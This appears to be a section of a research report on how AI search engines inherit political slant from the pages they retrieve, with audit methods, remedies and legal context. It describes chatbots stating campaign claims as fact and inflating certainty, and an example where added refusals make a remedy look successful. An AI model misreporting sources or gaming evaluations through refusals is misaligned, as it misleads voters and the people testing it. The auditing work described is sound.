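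The best evidence that omissions can favour one political side comes from a study of European Parliament debates. Cunningham and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006. Most of the models covered left-of-centre speakers more completely than others, and the Claude models showed this pattern most clearly. The gap arose mainly because the models left out what other speakers had said, rather than misrepresenting it.

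Speaking order also affected coverage. Several models gave less coverage to speakers in the middle of a debate, and two small models often left them out entirely. For one of those small models, the researchers could measure the partisan gap only when they used a method that covered the whole debate more evenly. If the campaign's pages always come first in the retrieved list, that position may explain why the campaign's arguments reach the answer.

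### Lost attribution

A citation check tests whether the cited page supports a claim, but readers see the claim without "According to this page" in front of it. "Owners of small buildings would sell" passes the check because the *Ledger* says so, even though the answer presents a campaign's prediction as a fact.

The auditor therefore counts the opinions, predictions and disputed estimates in the answer, and records how many are attributed to someone. The new answer has six, in claims 3 and 6–10. Only claim 3 is attributed ("Builders expect"), so the answer states the other five as fact.

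The EBU's journalists found significant problems of this kind in 6% of answers. In one, Copilot stated that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. In another, it presented as fact the White House's explanation of how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, although several economists had refuted it.

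Models also tend to make tentative claims sound firmer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for the New York Times. The level of certainty changed in 44% of GPT-5.4 nano's versions and in about 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The texts were scientific and medical, so the rates for political news may differ.

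The attribution check is hard to automate because people attribute statements in many ways. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested two methods on sentences from political news. In a sample of 200, searching for a list of words such as "said" found 45% of the attributions, and a language model found 60%.

Even the better method would produce many false alarms. Suppose the retrieved pages attribute 100 opinions, and the answers keep 70 of the attributions and drop 30. A model that finds 60% of attributions would find 18 of the 30 dropped ones in the pages and correctly report them. It would also find 42 of the 70 kept ones there, but miss about 17 of those in the answers and wrongly report them as dropped. Nearly half of its 35 reports would be false. There would be fewer false alarms if answers often copied the pages' wording, because the model would then miss the same phrases in both places. Either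 way, a person should read every case the model reports.

### Undisclosed interest

For this check, the auditor looks up who runs each cited site and counts the partisan ones that the answer names without identifying their owner. Good places to look are the site's footer, its "about" page, domain registrations and campaign finance reports. In the new answer, the *Ledger* and the *Weekly* both count, so the engine disclosed none of its partisan sources. It also didn't disclose that the campaign paid for the poll in claim 5. In NewsGuard's midterm audit, the chatbots identified a cited site as partisan in only one of 168 answers, which suggests that such omissions are the norm.

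The auditor should also record whether the site discloses its owner. The engine could have passed on a name printed in the site's footer, but if the site conceals its owner, as the *Ledger* does, the engine would have needed outside information, and its failure to name the owner is easier to excuse.

The rule has to be the same for both sides. The name of a party's page usually shows its affiliation, but a tenants' magazine owned by a union that campaigns for the cap would count as undisclosed, just as the *Ledger* does.

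### False corroboration

Claims 6 and 7 each link to two sites that look like separate publications, so a reader may think that two newsrooms confirmed them. But the same campaign runs both sites, and one story is a copy of the other. The auditor counts sites with the same owner or the same text as one source. The answer therefore cites three publications but only two independent sources, the news agency and the campaign.

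A program can find copied text by splitting each page into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences on two pages, a common measure of similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose the *Ledger*'s story has 500 sequences, the longer *Weekly* page has 1,200, and they share 450. Then *J* = 450/1,250 = 0.36, which might not look like copying. Dividing by the size of the shorter page instead gives 450/500 = 0.90, which shows that the *Weekly* reprinted nearly the whole story. Copied text shows that two pages are not independent, but it doesn't show that either is partisan, since many honest newspapers reprint agency reports.

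Two independent publishers may also rely on the same evidence. Citing the wire report for claim 3 would add a second publisher, but both pages rely on the builders' association. For important claims, the auditor should trace each page's information to its original source and count the distinct sources.

An answer's wording can also exaggerate agreement. In the EBU study, Gemini attributed views on climate change to "many experts" but named only a few organisations.

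### Does summarising usually add slant?

Summaries of single articles often reduce slant. The strongest evidence is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, which compares 13,777 US political articles with summaries by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser from February and March 2026. On average, the summary was less slanted than the original for 33% of right-leaning articles and 28% of left-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries.

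However, the browsers softened 41% of articles that favoured Republicans and only 23% of those hostile to them. The rates for articles about Democrats were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. Summaries of 1,000 favourable and 1,000 hostile articles about Republicans would therefore include about 590 favourable ones and 770 hostile ones. The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect how the articles expressed their views rather than a bias in the browsers.

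A neutral tone can also make a partisan source harder to recognise. If the *Ledger* wrote about "city hall's war on landlords", the phrase would alert a reader to its slant. A calm summary of the same story leaves out the phrase but keeps the $4 million estimate.

Studies of framing, meaning the choice of words and emphasis that suggests how to interpret an event, give mixed results:

- Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that news summaries by nine models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended towards the political centre.
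- Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of left, centre and right articles about the same event. The combined summaries gave centrist views too little space and partisan ones too much.
- Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 27 older systems. Nearly all the most capable ones framed political news more often than the human-written summaries did (about 53%). A framed summary doesn't have to favour a party, though.

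The first two results may differ because Huang and colleagues' models had to combine several articles, as an AI search engine does. The two studies also used different models and ways of classifying text. The reassuring results for browsers may therefore not apply to answers that draw on many pages, where the model also chooses whose arguments to include. Even a summary of a single article can drop one side. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) quotes an expert who objected that a summary included only the view that a judge was wrong.

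### How well raters agree

People agree much better on some of these judgements than on others.

| Judgement | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two texts sounds more certain (Belem and colleagues) | People with one another | Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 |
| Whether an extract gives a speaker's position accurately and completely (Cunningham and colleagues) | Experts with one another | 93% |
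| Whether an article supports a statement (*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*) | GPT-5.5 with people | 94% |
| How far left or right a text leans (same study) | GPT-5.2 with people | 80% |
| Whether a summary is framed (Pastorino and Moosavi) | Three-model jury with experts | Cohen's kappa of 0.616 |

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. The percentages don't correct for chance, so they make agreement look higher. Still, the pattern suggests asking raters narrow questions, such as "Does the answer mention that tenants became more likely to stay?", rather than "Is the answer misleading?"

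In the EBU's study, which used broader questions, the share of answers with opinions presented as fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. The EBU thinks some of the variation in its results probably comes from differences in how journalists applied the scale, in language and in available sources. An auditor should have at least two people rate the same answers, and should average several raters' scores when the judgement is about tone or certainty.

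### Who decides what an answer should include

Short answers have to leave out more than long ones. Copilot, which wrote the shortest answers in the EBU study, had significant problems with context in 23% of them, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. But length doesn't explain why the Measure 7 answer has eight points against the cap and none for it. The engine could have replaced the prediction about property tax with the tenants' union's view on evictions without making the answer longer.

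A harder objection to answer is that any list of main arguments is a political choice. One auditor might count cancelled projects, reluctant banks and landlords selling up as three arguments, while another might count them as one argument about housing supply. Auditors also have to decide whether to include the $600 saving, which comes from a party.

The auditor can make this choice less one-sided by asking a supporter and an opponent of the measure each to list the five points that a fair answer should contain. Both should write their lists before they see any answers. For Measure 7, the result might be:

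| Point | Supporter's list | Opponent's list | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer buildings are exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rental homes fell by 6% elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenants elsewhere became more likely to stay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evictions would fall | Yes | No | No |
| A typical renter would save $600 a year | Yes | No | No |
| Builders would cancel projects | No | Yes | Yes |
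| Enforcement would cost $4 million a year | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer contains four of the five points made by the cap's opponent and two of the supporter's. The hardest omission to defend is the finding that tenants became more likely to stay, because even the opponent thought a fair answer should include it.

Two opposing raters can still overlook the same thing. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system in which language models read an article from a progressive and a conservative perspective, then list what both leave out. For articles about Kashmir, the list consistently included independent verification of casualty figures. The test covered only 15 articles, so the method is best used to find points for people to consider. People with less common views can also help find omissions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked participants whether their own opinion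 was a minority one, to compare how well summaries represented each group. In Harlow Bay, an auditor might add a list from someone who thinks the cap is too weak.

Published rules further limit the auditor's freedom. They should specify how long the lists are, what evidence a point needs, and whether a passing mention counts as inclusion. An auditor could start from the toolkit published by the EBU and BBC, which describes what a good answer to a news question needs (accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing) and lists the ways answers fail. The toolkit reflects the values of public broadcasters, which not everyone shares, but anyone can read its standards and object to them.

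The rules must also set how much space each side should get, which depends on how neutrality is defined. Huang and colleagues measured both equal shares for each political position and shares in proportion to the source articles. The proportional rule has a serious drawback for AI search, because a side could gain space by opening more sites. The campaign against Measure 7 supplied three of the six retrieved pages, so it would already get half the answer.

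## Reducing inherited slant and testing the remedy

A developer can try to reduce inherited slant by changing which pages the model reads, how it uses them, or what the reader sees next to the links, but each option has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude or down-rank sources | The pages the model can read | Someone has to rate the sources |
| Show ratings or owners | What the reader sees beside a link | The answer itself stays the same |
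| Balance the pages | The mix of positions the model reads | Poorly supported positions can gain space |
| Instruct the model | How the model uses the pages | An instruction can't supply missing evidence |
| Decline to answer | Whether the reader gets an answer | People who ask about thinly covered races learn little |

### Excluding or down-ranking sources

The simplest remedy is to restrict the engine to approved sources. In June, NewsGuard launched a chatbot of this kind for $6 a month (NewsGuard, 2026). It answers only from about 12,000 sources the company considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. The approved sources include opinion sites from across the political spectrum, local news start-ups and government websites.

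Such a list would exclude the *Harlow Bay Ledger* as long as nobody had rated it, but it would also exclude a genuine newspaper that opened in the city last month. It would not reduce slant among the approved sources, because a reliable outlet can still take a side.

NewsGuard's announcement includes one sample comparison with other chatbots but no test results. NewsGuard contrasts the product with leading models, which it says repeat false claims 35% of the time, although it put that rate at 28.79% in May.

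Down-ranking keeps every page available but changes which ones the model reads first. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a method that extends Kim and colleagues' equation from one page to several:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *c*

*R* is the lean of the system's answers, *E*₁ is the lean of the page in first position, and *w*₁ measures how strongly the page in that position affects the model's answers. The constant *c* mainly reflects the model's own lean. After estimating the weights for a model, a program picks the most relevant pages that keep the predicted lean of the answers within 0.1 of zero.

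The researchers tested four small models from 2024 on 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). These are the results with five pages per question:

| Model | Lean before | Lean after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.250 | +0.040 | 99.9% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.365 | +0.080 | 89.3% |
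| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.420 | −0.040 | 87.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.135 | −0.130 | 100% |

In the last column, 100% means the model received the five most relevant of 20 candidate pages, and 0% means the five least relevant. The method worked for three models, with a modest loss of relevance. It failed for Gemma, which refused a third of the questions under ordinary retrieval.

The program had to favour conservative pages to offset the models' own liberal lean. An auditor who looked only at the sources would therefore find a conservative slant in a system whose answers were nearly balanced. The weights also differ between models, so a developer would need to re-estimate them after each model update.

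### Showing ratings or owners beside the citations

NewsGuard's browser extension began showing the company's ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini answers on 12 May 2026. NewsGuard's announcement mentions no agreement with OpenAI or Google, so only people who subscribe to the extension see the ratings. In one example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS on Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100.

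This kind of label appears after the model has written its answer, so it can't reduce the slant of the text. It can only help readers discount what they read, and NewsGuard reports no test of whether it does.

A label that names the owner requires less judgement than a score. "Run by the campaign against Measure 7" is a fact that both sides can check. Chatbots almost never gave this kind of information in NewsGuard's midterm audit. But some owners stay hidden, and NPR never found out who operated the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. Readers may take a missing label to mean that a site is independent, so "Owner unknown" would be a safer default.

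A developer could instead hide outlets' names from the model. Dai and colleagues found in an experiment that this reduced the preference for left-leaning outlets, but they advise against it because names also help a model tell established journalism from unverified sites. Without names, the *Ledger* and the news agency would look equally trustworthy.

### Who should rate the sources

Exclusion lists and reliability labels give power to whoever rates the outlets. NewsGuard's journalists score outlets out of 100 on nine criteria that the company calls apolitical. Conservative critics such as Sibarium dispute that.

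The dispute has also reached the courts. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, acted against NewsGuard after complaints from the conservative broadcaster Newsmax, and that NewsGuard sued. Techdirt sides with NewsGuard and argues that ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered from an FTC investigation and from a merger settlement in the advertising industry.

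Letting the language model rate the sources doesn't avoid the problem. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models could rate most of them, but their default ratings favoured liberal outlets, and assigning a model a partisan role shifted its ratings towards that side. These models are now old, so a developer would have to repeat the test on a current one. If the pattern persists, an engine that down-ranks outlets its own model rates poorly would add that model's slant to the choice of pages.

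A developer can at least publish its source list, explain each exclusion and offer a way to appeal. An auditor can then rerun the test with a second list made by a rater with different politics. If both lists reduce the slant by a similar amount, the result doesn't depend much on who did the rating.

### Balancing the pages the model reads

Yang and colleagues, whose dose experiment showed that one-sided pages shift a model's answers, also tested a way to reverse the shift. They placed a program between the retrieval system and the language model. It selects five pages in three steps:

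1. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 pages as for, against or neutral.
2. The program takes the two highest-ranked pages in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral page. If any group is short, it searches down to rank 50.
3. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked remaining pages, whatever their position.

Alongside this, the researchers warned the model that the pages might be unbalanced and asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. They tested each measure separately on Claude Opus 4.8 at the two highest doses of one-sided pages. The table shows the stance scores.

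| One-sided pages added | No remedy | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favour, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing removed more of the slant than the instruction did. At the highest dose of added pages favouring the proposal, balancing alone removed 59% of the slant, the instruction alone removed 31%, and the two together removed 94%. When the added pages argued against the proposal, the instruction removed only about a tenth of the slant.

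Choosing pages for variety is a poor substitute for balancing them by position, because five pages can make different arguments and still all take the same side. The researchers also tried a standard method that picks pages with different content, regardless of their position. At the highest dose against, this method gave the model slightly fewer of the added pages than balancing did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing.

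The full method also worked on models from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, bringing their scores to between −0.034 and +0.063. It did not seem to harm ordinary answers. On a collection without added pages, GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 4.0 without it, while accuracy hardly changed. Classifying 20 pages took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer.

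#### Where balancing fails

The classifier sometimes mistakes an attack on one thing for opposition to another. For a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two pages as against the machines because they used harsh language, but the pages were criticising online voting. The model then received four pages in favour and none against. At least one of the five chosen pages had the wrong label in 30% of questions when the added pages were in favour, and in 23% when they were against. The method reduced the average slant despite these errors, but someone who asks a single question may still get a slanted answer.

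Yang and colleagues also don't report how many individual answers gave both sides, so one-sided answers may have cancelled each other out, as Grok's did in The Washington Post's test. As in the dose experiment, the model had to answer from the five pages alone, so the effect may be smaller in a commercial engine.

The quota also ignores ownership. The second Measure 7 answer drew on six pages: two *Ledger* stories and a *Harbour Business Weekly* page from the campaign against the cap, one page from the party that backs it, a neutral wire report and a neutral university study. If the program finds no other pages, it fills four of its five places with the *Ledger* stories, the party page and the wire report. The last place goes to the *Harbour Business Weekly* if it ranks above the study. The model then receives three campaign pages but not the study's finding that tenants in the other city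 became more likely to stay in their homes. A limit of one page per owner would prevent this.

### Telling the model to be balanced

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to avoid bias, but Dai and colleagues found that this can backfire. One version of their instruction asked for an answer and citations that were "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". A second version also told the model to analyse the possible political bias of each article first. In nearly all cases, both versions made the models prefer left-leaning outlets even more.

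This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Dai and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Which of two articles the model cited | Which side the answer favoured |
| Pages | One from each side | Five, often with one side over-represented |
| Outlet names | Visible in the main test | Absent |
| Instruction | A general request to avoid bias | A warning about unbalanced pages, with advice on weighing them |
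| Models | Five from 2024 | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The results may conflict mainly because the models received different pages. Dai and colleagues' models already had one article from each side, so the evidence had no imbalance for the instruction to correct. Yang and colleagues described a real imbalance in their instruction and told the model what to do about it. The outlet names probably don't explain the contradiction. The gaps between the versions with real, missing and swapped names stayed about the same under the new instructions, which suggests that the preference grew even when the model saw no names.

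Newer models may also follow such instructions better. Nobody seems to have tried both instructions on the same model and pages, so the reason the results differ is uncertain. The two results are compatible, because a model could cite left-leaning outlets more often and still write a more balanced answer. A developer who adds an instruction should therefore measure slant in the citations as well as the text.

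### False balance when the evidence is lopsided

Yang and colleagues used only questions without a widely accepted answer, for which equal space is a reasonable target. Zhao and colleagues say that their target of equal frequencies follows from how they designed their questions and is not a general requirement. Voters also ask about false claims, for which equal space is not a reasonable target.

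Suppose someone asks whether US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia, and the engine retrieves 50 pages. Two support the claim, 46 reject it and two are neutral. The fixed quota gives the model five pages, including the two that support the claim, so their share rises from 4% to 40%. If those two pages ranked 41st and 48th, ordinary retrieval would leave them out, but the quota would include them.

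If nobody had published a supporting page, the program would have filled those places with other pages and the answer would probably have been sound. So two pages are enough to make a settled question look disputed, and an operation like the Pravda network can publish them with almost no effort. The instruction offers some protection because it asks for a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested". But the model has to judge that from pages chosen under the quota, which already make the question look contested.

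A developer can limit the quota to questions of value and choose pages for factual questions by the quality of their evidence. For Measure 7, the developer would use pages from both sides to answer "Is the cap worth it?" but the university study to answer "Did the other city lose rental homes?", even if two websites deny the study's finding. Alternatively, the developer can apply the quota only if each side has at least two reliable pages with different owners. Both rules again raise the problem of who judges reliability, and no published study has tested either on political questions.

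### Declining to answer

In a data void, the safest response may be to admit that there is too little information to answer. NewsGuard's early tests suggest that refusals prevented some errors. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that ten chatbots gave 300 responses in the first round of NewsGuard's monthly monitor. Of these, 90 repeated a false claim, 122 debunked it and 88 did neither, so 42% of the 212 responses that addressed the claim were wrong.

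NewsGuard (2025) later found that the rate of false claims nearly doubled as companies made chatbots less likely to refuse, so some of the new errors probably replaced refusals. Because other refusals will have become accurate corrections, the rate of false claims alone can't show whether refusing more often would help.

A developer can't rely on the model to detect a data void. Without any pages, Gemma 2 refused to answer 89% of Zhao and colleagues' political questions, and Mistral refused 65.5%. With a single page, the rates fell to 15.5% and 0%. If the only page about a council candidate comes from the candidate's own campaign, a model like these will probably answer from it.

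The engine therefore needs a separate rule, such as requiring two pages with different owners before it compares candidates. If it finds only one, it can still give a limited answer: "The only page I found about this candidate's housing policy comes from a site that promotes the candidate." It can also link to the election office. This answer tells the voter more than a refusal would and doesn't present publicity as news.

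A rule that the engine must decline a question when it finds too few sources can favour incumbents, even if it applies equally to all candidates. Newspapers write more about incumbents than about challengers, so the engine would decline more questions about challengers. The developer should compare refusal rates by party and by incumbency before introducing the rule.

### What the law requires

US federal rules on ideological neutrality apply to AI systems that the government buys, not to the ones that voters use. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies must carry out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". New federal contracts for language models must require political neutrality and truthful answers to factual questions. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, told its contracting staff in May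 to include these requirements in their contracts.

Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and tests, and give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests and for features that make a model cite its sources. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

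The neutrality principle forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see. Slant that an engine picks up from its search results would probably not break that rule, although a false answer could still violate the truthfulness requirement.

The FTC may extend federal oversight to consumer products. In a proposed policy statement, it argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for ideological goals it doesn't disclose. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that this would include changes made to comply with a state AI law. According to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), the draft emphasises disclosure instead of a ban, and policy statements are normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. Comments closed on 31 July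 2026, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, objects that the draft does not explain how the First Amendment would allow the FTC to police such speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. If the FTC adopted the draft, a company that secretly down-ranked outlets for their politics would run a greater legal risk than one that published its ranking rules.

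The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require political neutrality. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. Companies that run designated services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public debate, freedom of expression and media pluralism. They must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. A stand-alone chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it or its search function.

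A provider could meet these duties with any of the remedies above, as long as it can justify the choice. Harm to media pluralism is one of the listed risks, so a provider that excluded many small outlets from its search engine to protect an election might create a second risk that it would have to assess.

### Testing a remedy before and after

A remedy can appear to work because the news changed, because the developer tuned it to the test questions, or because the engine stopped answering. The following protocol guards against all three.

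1. **Hold out whole topics.** Before building the remedy, the developer sets aside some topics and doesn't look at them again until the final test. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier this way, always testing it on topics that it had not seen. Holding out single questions is not enough, because questions on the same topic retrieve many of the same pages.
2. **Add control questions.** Besides neutral questions on contested issues, the test needs false claims, to detect false balance, and simple facts such as polling dates, to detect lost accuracy.
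3. **Run both versions on the same days.** The developer sends each question to the old and the new version in random order, several times each.
4. **Compare the same questions.** The stance scores should cover only questions that both versions answered. The refusals get their own count for each side.
5. **Check claims and citations.** People who don't know which version wrote an answer check its accuracy, its citations and its coverage of the main arguments.

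An outside auditor usually can't run the old version of an engine after the company has replaced it, but a second engine that didn't change can serve as a comparison. If the changed engine's score moves 0.22 closer to zero and the other engine's moves 0.10 closer, the remedy probably accounts for about 0.12.

#### How refusals can imitate success

Suppose the developer of the Harlow Bay engine tests a remedy with 200 neutral questions about ballot measures in other cities. The old version answers 190 of them, and the new version answers 150, all of which the old version also answered.

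| | Old version, all answers | Old version, questions both answered | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the measure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neutral | 90 | 88 | 95 |
| Against the measure | 80 | 42 | 35 |
| Refused | 10 | – | 50 |
| Stance score | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

On the 150 questions that both versions answered, the new version is only slightly more balanced, with its score improving from −0.15 to −0.10. The overall score improves more, from −0.32 to −0.10, but more than three-quarters of that gain comes from 40 new refusals, nearly all of them on questions where the old version had opposed the measure. Refusing may be the right response to some of those questions.

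To guard against this, Yang and colleagues compared only questions with valid answers under both conditions. They also recalculated the results with every refusal counted as for, neutral or against. The direction of the improvement stayed the same each time.

#### How much accuracy a remedy may cost

The developer should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable. Finding no statistically significant loss isn't enough, because a small test could miss a large loss. Suppose the limit is three percentage points and about 90% of claims are accurate in both versions. People would have to check at least 770 claims from each version to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that extends three points either way.

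The test also needs a limit on how far performance on the control questions can fall. If the old version rejected 48 of 50 false claims and the new one rejects 40 and calls the other ten disputed, the remedy has created false balance, even if the new version's stance score is good.

The developer should repeat the test every few months with new topics, because campaigns will adapt. Once campaigns learn that an engine reserves one place in five for a neutral page, they have a reason to publish pages that sound neutral.
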